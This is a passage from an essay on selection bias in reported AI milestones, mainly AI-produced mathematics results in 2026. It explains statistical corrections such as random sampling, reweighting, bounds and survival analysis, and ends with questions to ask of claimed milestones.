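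Errors have made less difference. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) says mathematicians generally agree that OpenAI's results range from work at the level of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, to claims that are wrong. But by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn only three proofs and repaired 14, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Even if 30 of the 372 proofs were wrong, the rate would still be 8.6%.

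Leech and colleagues contrast OpenAI's 9% with a rate of 45% in one of its earlier announcements. The rate can drop without the models getting worse, because it depends on which problems are included. Suppose a model can solve 45 of the 100 most promising problems on a list of 4,000 and 327 of the other 3,900. Its developer could truthfully report 45% for the 100 most promising problems or 9% for the whole list.

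Comparisons within one test are more reliable, but First Proof's small batches limit the conclusions it can support. If a system always had an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score would still rise by two or more points from one batch of ten to the next about one time in five, by luck alone. Stronger evidence of progress is that ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra both improved while their costs fell, although their results are not independent because one system uses the other.

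### FrontierMath Erdős

Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom designed a test to avoid most of the faults that Tao described. Bloom chose the problems that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 open problems on his site. A human solution to any of them should deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The selection came to 68 conjectures from 65 problems. Adamczewski and Bloom published the full list with the results, so the failures count as much as the successes.

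Bloom admits that the choice is personal. For example, seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and one new idea could conceivably settle all seven. The list is also deliberately harder than the site as a whole. A score on it therefore doesn't measure what share of all Erdős problems AI could solve, but it largely removes the suspicion that AI solved mainly neglected problems.

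Five models each made one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. They had no internet access or human help, but they could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, settled none.

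GPT-6 Astra settled a third conjecture in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the solution cost $405 and the other models had a limit of $300. They had initially underestimated the cost because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so they used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high.

They then tried GPT-6 Astra again on most of the conjectures, often with larger budgets or a different set-up. It settled five of the 68 in at least one attempt.

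| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and is probably the oldest of his problems that was still open. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that if such a set has *n* members, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest member can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is large enough.

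The five solutions look less impressive next to the failures. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture settled, compared with roughly $10,000 in the benchmark run. Some of the extra money went on solving the same conjectures again. Adamczewski and Bloom also report 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, none of which succeeded. If every one of those attempts had the same chance *s* of success, the chance of 172 failures in a row would be

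$$(1-s)^{172}$$

This falls below 5% when *s* is above about 1.7%, so GPT-6 Astra's average chance on the remaining conjectures was probably below 2% at the budgets they used.

The repeated attempts also show that an average success rate of 3% or 7% is a poor guide to how the model does on any particular problem. It succeeded on problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts and failed on most of the others every time.

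They also make the comparison between models more convincing. A score of two against zero could easily be luck, since a model with an expected score of two would get zero about 13% of the time. But on problems 74 and 126, at least, the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was clearly better. It solved both every time, always for less than $300, while the other four models failed in all eight of their attempts on them.

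The scores probably understate what the models can do in mathematics. A model may find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard theorems that Lean's library doesn't yet include. Adamczewski and Bloom also give no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply some famous unsolved problem, though mathematicians would value such a result.

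Later models will need a shorter list, because the five published solutions may enter their training data. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest comparing models only on conjectures that were still open at every model's training cutoff. This keeps the comparison fair but makes the average problem harder, since the conjectures easiest for AI will be removed first.

### Older lists

Success rates measure how well a system does on a set of problems, but not whether mathematicians and machines together are now solving important problems faster than before. Measuring that requires following a list of such problems for years, regardless of who or what solves them.

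*How much has discovery accelerated?* did this in August 2026 with five well-known lists.

| List | When fixed | Progress up to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| David Hilbert's problems | 1900 | 12 of 28 parts settled, the last in 1998 |
| Stephen Smale's problems | 1998 | 5 of 18 settled, one with AI's help |
| Millennium Prize problems | 2000 | 1 of 7 settled, in 2002–2003 |
| The Open Problems Project, on computational geometry | Maintained over many years | 17 of 78 settled, 13 of them by 2010 |
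| Ben Green's 100 open problems | 2018, with later revisions | 13 settled from 2019 to 2025, then two and half of another |

It found only weak evidence of acceleration. AI had helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture from Smale's list, one of Green's problems and half of another. Just under two problems a year from Green's list had been solved previously. At that rate, we would expect about 1.2 to be solved in eight months, and three or more would be solved about one time in eight by chance. The recent burst could therefore be luck, even if we count the half-solved problem as solved.

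There are enough Erdős problems to show a trend, but the dates of their solutions are unreliable. The survey dated each solution by the paper cited on Bloom's site, although Bloom warns against using the citations this way. By those dates, solutions became more frequent in 2024 and again in 2026. The survey gives no good explanation for the first rise. One plausible cause is that Bloom's site was attracting more readers at the time. If more people try a set of neglected problems, the number of solutions will rise even if neither humans nor machines have become better at mathematics.

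The survey also covered seven records of improvement in algorithms, including the speed of scheduling software and the strength of the chess program Stockfish, which showed no clear acceleration. The change in mathematics during 2026 therefore did not extend equally to all areas.

On the Millennium list, one of the older lists, people had settled one of the seven problems in the 26 years before September. AI systems, or people working with them, then settled two more in under three months. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits the second proof to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, working with the company's internal Claude models.

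The Clay Mathematics Institute fixed the Millennium list in 2000, so nobody could have chosen its problems to suit modern AI. But the list has only seven problems, and it overlaps with other lists. The Riemann hypothesis is also on Hilbert's list and Smale's, so anyone who added up progress on all three would count a proof of it three times.

### The 100 most-discussed problems

djbinder followed a larger set of problems, which the analysis ranked by how often papers mention them. In the six months before December 2026, 32 of the top 100 fell. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

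At most 31 solutions in 34 years is an average of less than one a year, while 32 in six months is a rate of 64 a year. That is about 70 times the earlier average and 16 times the rate in the best earlier year.

An independent record gives a similar figure for the earlier pace. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list of conjectures that researchers found on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked again in 2020. They used a method that allows for censoring, so that the still-open conjectures count for the years they have been open. They estimated that half of notable conjectures remain unsolved after about 100 years, with the same chance of a solution in each year. The share still open after *t* years is then

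$$2^{-t/100}$$

Of 100 such conjectures, mathematicians would solve about 21 in 34 years, which is consistent with djbinder's figure of fewer than 32. In six months they would solve about a third of a conjecture on average. AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort this estimate. For example, a conjecture that someone proves within a year may never become famous as a conjecture, and leaving it out would make the average wait look too long.

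djbinder's ranking could itself exaggerate the acceleration. A solution attracts new papers, so a problem that AI solved in October might have entered the top 100 partly because of its solution. In the other direction, mathematicians may stop discussing a problem long after someone solves it, and a ranking based on recent papers would then leave out many of the successes of the 1990s. How much these effects matter depends on which years' papers the count includes.

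These selection biases would have to be very large to explain the whole result. Suppose half of the 32 problems were on the list only because AI had solved them, and the list had missed three out of every four earlier solutions. The earlier rate would then be up to 124 solutions in 34 years, or 3.6 a year, and the recent rate would be 32 a year, still nearly nine times as fast.

OpenAI's October results offer another check on whether AI was solving mostly obscure problems. Leech and colleagues report that the release included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). That is 18% of the list, about twice OpenAI's success rate on everything it tried. If OpenAI did not try all 500, its success rate on the listed problems it did try was higher than 18%.

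This evidence has weaknesses. Language models made the ranking by comparing problems in pairs, and ProofAtlas describes it as a model-based assessment, not an expert consensus. The edition is dated 6 October, the day of the release, so the ranking is less certain to be independent of the results than a list from 2000. ProofAtlas also warns that it has not freshly checked the literature on every problem. Still, a language model would have to judge importance very badly to place 90 neglected curiosities among the 500 most important problems in mathematics.

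Correcting for selection gave very different results in January and December. In January, counting the failures showed that AI could solve only one or two in a hundred Erdős problems, far fewer than the headlines suggested. By December, tracking the problems that mathematicians discuss most showed progress accelerating as dramatically as any headline claimed. The January estimate was right for the models of the time but badly wrong by the end of the year.

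### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

Many of the best-known AI results of 2026 disproved conjectures. AI disproved the unit distance conjecture and Erdős's first problem, and Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. OpenAI's Astra constructed a non-sofic group, an algebraic object that mathematicians had long failed to find. Someone who knew only these cases could easily conclude that AI is good at searching for strange objects but not at constructing general proofs.

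Such results might be overrepresented because mathematicians can often check a counterexample quickly, while a long proof may take months to read. Benchmarks can add to the effect. Problems in Epoch AI's checkable set require a particular object, such as a matrix or a polynomial, because a program can't otherwise verify the answer. The set therefore excludes most open problems, which require a general proof.

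The larger counts don't support the belief. Leech and colleagues found that 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results from the previous decade. We need the human figure to judge whether a fifth is a lot.

These figures describe what AI has produced, which is not quite the same as what it is best at. If 1,000 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems were false conjectures and the rest were true, the model would have succeeded on 7.8% of the false ones and 9.8% of the true ones, counting every result that was not a counterexample as a proof. If only 400 were false, it would have succeeded on 19.5% of the false ones and 8.2% of the true ones, and would be more than twice as good at counterexamples. Nobody knows which split is closer to the truth, because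 most of the 4,000 problems are still open.

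## Methods for correcting the record

Mathematicians could correct the record of AI successes in their field because they had written down so many problems beforehand. The methods they used also work for other tasks, and so do several that statisticians developed for medicine and surveys. Some of these methods have to be in place before anyone tests a machine, while others are meant to repair a selective record afterwards.

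### Random samples and fixed lists

The most dependable method is to state the population, draw tasks from it at random, test machines on every task drawn and report all the results. Every task then has the same chance of inclusion, so the covariance in the formula for selection bias is zero. Some random error remains. If machines can do a share *p* of the population and the sample contains *n* tasks, the typical error is

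$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is about 5 percentage points for 100 tasks when *p* is 50%.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared a program for applying legal rules with leading language models on tasks from LegalBench, a collection of 162 tests of legal reasoning. On hand-picked tasks, which involved rules with several conditions, the program beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 by as much as 41 points. The researchers then drew six more tasks at random from the 153 they had not yet used, and committed to using them before reading their descriptions. On these, the program led the two Claude models by only one to three points. Six tasks are too few to rule out large leads elsewhere. If the program had a big advantage on a tenth of the 153 tasks, a random draw of six would include none of those tasks about half the time.

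A random sample describes only the population it was drawn from, so the result depends on which population the researcher chooses. Suppose machines can do all the work in nine occupations with 1,000 workers each, and none of the work in a tenth occupation with 91,000. A researcher who samples occupations at random will estimate that machines can do 90% of them, while one who samples workers at random will estimate that machines can do the jobs of 9%. Both estimates are unbiased, but only the second measures how much of the workforce machines could replace.

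Mathematicians face a similar choice. Adamczewski and Bloom describe OEIS Open, a test of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. They consider the conjectures' mathematical significance uncertain, so a high score would be weak evidence of ability in important mathematics. FrontierMath Erdős has the opposite limitation because its problems are deliberately difficult.

Small random samples of tasks can also be a poor way to rank AI systems. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) picked small subsets of tasks from eight benchmarks and checked whether they ranked agents in the same order as the full benchmark. The worst rank correlation for random subsets was −0.19, on a scientific programming test, which means the ranking was weakly reversed. For subsets of medium-difficulty tasks, the worst was 0.56. But tasks chosen for their difficulty can't show an agent's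 success rate on the whole benchmark, so a researcher who wants both that and a ranking may need two samples.

For famous problems, a list fixed in advance is usually the best substitute for a random sample, especially if the people who choose it aren't selling the AI. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports attempts on all ten problems in a batch that outside mathematicians chose.

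Even fixed lists change: on 31 July 2026, Epoch AI expanded its set of checkable problems to 50 and removed two because their checking programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution. Such changes do little harm if the makers date each version and make changes for reasons unrelated to which problems AI has solved. ProofAtlas handles changes well by keeping solved problems from earlier editions on its site with their original ranks.

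Removing tasks because of their results is more dangerous. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a statistical study of time-horizon data, advises against filtering tasks by outcome. In one of its examples, dropping the tasks that all or none of the other models solved raised an estimate from its true value of 1 to about 1.69.

### Reweighting the cases people noticed

When only a selected sample exists, a researcher can try to correct for the selection by inverse-probability weighting, which weights each case by 1 divided by its chance of getting into the sample. In an example from *Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals* (2025), a case with a chance of 0.1 gets a weight of 10, so it represents itself and nine similar cases missing from the sample.

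In the example of 400 tasks, people noticed 5 tasks in each matching cell (easy for both or hard for both) and 60 in each mixed cell. Dividing each count by the chance that a task in that cell is noticed gives 5 / 0.05 = 100 and 60 / 0.60 = 100. This restores all four cells to their true size, and phi goes from −0.85 back to zero.

The correction works only if the weights are right. The table keeps the chance for mixed tasks at 60% and shows how the result changes with the chance assumed for matching tasks.

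| Assumed chance of noticing a matching task | Estimated tasks in each matching cell | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 250 | +0.43 |
| 5% (correct) | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 50 | −0.33 |
| 60% (no correction) | 8 | −0.85 |

A researcher who guessed 2% would conclude that the same tasks tend to be hard for people and machines, and one who guessed 10% would conclude the opposite. Small counts add to the uncertainty because, at the correct rate, each matching task that people happen to notice or miss changes the estimated total by 20.

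The right rates are hard to find because a task's chance of being noticed depends partly on how hard it is for machines, which is unknown for untested tasks. A researcher could estimate the rates by drawing tasks at random, testing machines on them and counting how many had appeared in the press, but that sample would already give an estimate of phi without reweighting. Reweighting is more useful when researchers can use a small, expensive random sample to estimate the rates for a much larger collection of noticed tasks.

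*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) checked a reweighted estimate against the known result for the full set of problems. It examined tests of whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer, which researchers often run only on problems the model got right. The measured rate of faithful reasoning was about 58% on those problems, compared with 50.7% on all problems. The study then reweighted the correct cases using the number of steps in each problem, since the model was less likely to solve longer ones. This lowered the estimate to 56.4%, or 55.5% with a more flexible method, removing only 23% to 34% of the error. The number of steps evidently captured only part of the difference between the problems the model solved and the rest.

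Researchers have also proposed weights that make benchmark scores reflect how people use AI. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that GLUE and SuperGLUE mostly average their tasks equally, and recommends weighting each task by its share of actual use. If a model scores 95% on emails and 40% on tax questions, the equal average is 67.5%. The weighted average is 89.5% for someone whose requests are 90% emails and 10% tax questions, and 45.5% for someone with the opposite mix. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) gives a way to estimate such weighted scores. Like every reweighting method, it requires the test to include every kind of task that occurs in use. No study seems to have reweighted past AI milestones by how likely each was to be noticed.

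### Bounds for tasks that nobody could notice

Weighting can't recover tasks that had no chance of being noticed, because any weight times zero is still zero. Suppose people never noticed tasks that are hard for both humans and machines. The correct weights would restore the other three cells to 100 tasks each, but the fourth could hold any number *d*, and phi would be

$$\phi = \frac{d-100}{2(d+100)}$$

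This value is −0.5 if there are no tasks in the fourth cell, and approaches +0.5 as their number grows. An honest researcher would report the whole range. If the researcher had reason to think the fourth cell held at most 200 tasks, the upper limit would fall to about +0.17.

The same approach works for success rates. If researchers have examined a share *q* of a population, and machines can do a share *m* of the tasks they examined, then

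$$qm \;\le\; \text{true share} \;\le\; qm + (1-q)$$

Suppose researchers have tested machines on 600 tasks from a list of 1,000, and machines can do 300 of those 600. The share of the whole list that machines can do is then between 30% and 70%. If researchers tested the most promising tasks first, machines can probably do no more than half of the other 400, which lowers the upper limit to 50%.

With a small *q*, the range is too wide to be useful. GDPval covers 44 of about 790 occupations, so even if a model could do all the work in those 44, the share of occupations it could fully handle might be anywhere from 6% to 100%. Narrowing that range requires more data or an assumption about how the other occupations compare with those 44.

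### Survival analysis with delayed entry

Selection distorts estimates of how long machines take to solve a task when people start tracking the task late or when it is still unsolved at the end of the study. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can correct for both. For each task, it needs the dates when machines first attempted it, when people started tracking it, and when machines solved it or, if it is unsolved, when someone last checked.

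Suppose we measure how long each task takes to automate, starting from the first attempt. Researchers first try to automate task A in year 0 and succeed in year 10. They first try B in year 15 and succeed in year 20, and first try C in year 5 and succeed in year 30. They first try D in year 0 and still haven't succeeded by year 40. Only the three solved tasks have known durations, which are 10, 5 and 25 years, so the median is 10 years.

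The corrected calculation looks at each year in which machines solve a task. If *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of noticed, unsolved tasks just before year *t*<sub>i</sub>, and machines solve *d*<sub>i</sub> of them in that year, the estimated share still unsolved after *t* years is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

| Year | Tasks people are following | Task solved | Share still unsolved |
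|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A, C, D | A | 2/3 |
| 20 | B, C, D | B | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 |
| 30 | C, D | C | 4/9 × 1/2 = 2/9 |

The share first falls below half in year 20, so the corrected median is 20 years, twice the visible median. B doesn't count in year 10 because nobody was tracking it then. If machines had solved it before year 15, it would never have entered the record as an open task.

In this example, most of the correction comes from timing each task from its first attempt. Doing this for A, B and C, with no other adjustment, also gives a median of 20 years. The full method makes more difference to the slowest tasks. An estimate based only on the three solved tasks has machines solving every task within 30 years, while the corrected curve leaves 2/9 unsolved.

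Four tasks are too few for a reliable estimate. By the usual formula, the 95% range for the share still unsolved after 20 years runs from zero to about 95%. The early part of a curve is especially unreliable when few tasks are being followed. If A had been the only task followed in year 10, solving it would have dropped the curve to zero permanently.

The method also assumes that the timing of observation is unrelated to the timing of success. For censoring, *NeuralSurv* (2025) states that the time observation ends must be independent of the time the event happens, among cases with the same known features. Delayed entry requires the same independence for the time observation begins. Late interest violates this requirement because people notice a task when machines are close to mastering it.

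The resulting error can be large. Suppose researchers first attempt 20 tasks in the same year, and machines then solve one a year, so the true median is ten years. If people notice each task two years before machines solve it (or at the start, for the first one), they are following only two tasks each time one is solved. The estimated share still unsolved therefore halves every year, and the "corrected" median is one year. Delayed entry is a good correction when people notice tasks late for unrelated reasons, such as the launch of a website, but a bad one when the machines' progress attracted their attention. In that case, researchers need a list of tasks made before the progress happened.

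### Waiting times for conjectures

In 2010 New Scientist forecast when P versus NP would be solved, based on how long 18 other mathematical problems had taken to solve. P versus NP asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. The magazine put the chance of a solution by 2024 at about 50%. A reader objected that the method used only problems that people had solved.

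Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, revisited how long conjectures take to prove, using 144 from Wikipedia, 84 of them still open. Their data were consistent with each conjecture having a constant 1% chance of being solved each year, which implies an average wait of 100 years.

They also found that the number of new conjectures was growing by about 2% a year. Most conjectures were therefore too young to have had a long wait. If the chance of a solution each year is *λ* and the number of new conjectures grows at a rate *a*, their model implies that

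$$\text{average wait among solved conjectures} = \frac{1}{\lambda+a}$$

With *λ* = 0.01 and *a* = 0.02, this is about 33 years. Someone who looked only at solved conjectures would think the average wait was a third of its true length.

Hisano and Sornette, like AI Impacts, warn that such a list probably omits many conjectures that were settled quickly, which would make the average wait look too long instead. They conclude that the data are too sparse, and mathematics has changed too much, for a firm answer.

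They nevertheless gave P versus NP a 41% chance of being solved by 2024. That figure matches a 1% chance per year over the 53 years after the problem was posed in 1971. But the problem was still unsolved in 2012, and at 1% a year, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was only about 11%, or 13% if the rate grew by 2% a year. Unless the rate in 2012 was already much higher than 1%, the forecast seems to have counted years in which the outcome was already known, which is a version of the error that delayed entry corrects.

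No study seems to have applied survival analysis with delayed entry to a broad set of AI tasks. Data would be scarce even for published benchmarks. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found results at three or more dates for only 1,935 of its 3,765 benchmarks (51%). A study limited to those benchmarks would leave out many tests that researchers had lost interest in.

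### Counting effort

Effort adjustment measures a problem's difficulty by how many attempts people have made, or how much money or computation they have spent, including on failures, instead of by how many years have passed. Years are a poor measure when hardly anyone is working on the problem.

Survival analysis also works on this scale. *Too much information* (2022) uses it to study the running times of programs that search for solutions to logical formulas, treating runs that the researchers stop early as censored. If one problem takes $50 of computing to solve, another takes $200, and researchers give up on a third after $300, the average for the two solved problems is $125. The survival curve gives a median of $200 because it includes the unsolved problem.

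Giving every system the same budget is simpler. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), the group runs each model four times on each of its checkable problems, with an output limit of one million tokens (words or parts of words) per run. Any fixed limit is partly arbitrary, as was the $300 limit that GPT-6 Astra exceeded on Erdős's first problem.

Money is also an unstable unit, because the same sum buys more computing each year. Even a published cost can be ambiguous. Willison took OpenAI's August announcement to mean that it spent up to $2,000 on each of ten results. But OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that "the total number of tokens" needed to solve "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000. If that covers all ten, each solution cost about $200 on average. With a success rate of 1% to 5%, the cost per solution including failures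 would then be $4,000 to $20,000, a tenth of what Willison's reading implies.

Human effort is harder to measure because mathematicians seldom record the time they spend on ideas that fail. The number of papers on a problem is a rough guide, but it excludes unpublished attempts. Registers such as Left to Solve could supply better figures for AI, if people report their failures as reliably as their successes. Nobody seems to have ranked AI milestones in general by total effort, though Grace's comparison of chess ratings with doublings of computer power comes close for one game.

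### Testing older systems on newer tests

When a task attracts interest late, researchers can sometimes reconstruct the record of earlier progress by running old systems on a new test. METR's time-horizon record goes back to 2019 because its researchers ran models as old as GPT-2 on tasks they assembled years later. This method requires working copies of the old systems, and companies often withdraw commercial models. Old models may also fail because they can't use the tools that a newer test provides, so they look less capable than they were.

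A newer model's training data may include the test's answers, which can't be true of a model trained before the test existed. Suppose an old model can solve 30% of the questions and a new one can solve 40%, but the new one has also memorised the answers to a random quarter of all the questions. It will score 55%, so a real gain of 10 points will look like 25. The best protection is to use a test written after every model in the comparison has finished training, or problems that nobody had solved by then.

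If the old systems no longer exist, statistics can fill some of the gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on a single scale, using the models that took more than one test as links. In a simple version of this approach, a model of ability *a* succeeds on a test of difficulty *b* with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

Suppose an old model scored 80% on an old test, and a new model scores 98% on it and 50% on a newer one. The formula implies that the old model would have scored about 8% on the newer test, although it never took that test. If the new model had scored 99% on the old test, the estimate would be 4%, so estimates that depend on a nearly saturated test are unreliable. The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is doubtful for systems that are much better at some tasks than others.

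*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also used its scale to check whether optimising for particular benchmarks had exaggerated progress. It compared nine benchmarks that AI developers had optimised for with ten that they had not. The ability estimates from the two sets differed by about two months' progress, not much more than would be expected from splitting the benchmarks at random. This is good evidence that optimising for benchmarks did not explain most of the measured progress up to 2025, though it can't show how well models did on work that no benchmark covers.

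### Questions to ask about a claimed milestone

A reader can check a claimed milestone for most of these biases by asking a few questions. OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October 2026 is a useful example because it came with more information than most announcements. A week earlier, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026), by an independent group of mathematicians, had set out what AI companies should disclose.

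1. How many attempts failed? OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Its August announcement of ten results had given no such total. In September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that a newer model had resolved more than 100. Anyone who followed only these totals would have seen 10, then 100, then 372 in under ten weeks, with no way to tell how much of the rise came from trying more problems.

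2. Who chose the problems, and when? AGMAI asked companies to explain their choice of problems, but OpenAI did not do so in the announcement itself. The success rate of 9% therefore applies to a population that outsiders can't easily describe. The 90 results on ProofAtlas' list of 500 are easier to interpret.

3. Had people been trying to solve them? The presence of those 90 problems on a list of the most important ones suggests that many had received serious attention. To be sure, a reader would need to look up the earlier work on each problem.

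4. What did the results cost, including the failures? Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 of computing for an average result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, that becomes about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. This is still far below the millions of dollars that OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes problem, so the October results are better evidence of what the model can do cheaply.

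5. How much did people help? Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. That leaves little room for step-by-step guidance, but outsiders can check the prompts for only ten results. Epoch AI counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI, and it refused to count one solution because its human authors could not separate their own contribution from the machine's.

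6. Could an older system have done it? The announcement includes no comparison with earlier models. Running the August model on the same 4,000 problems, with the same budget, would show how much of the increase from ten results to 372 came from a better model.
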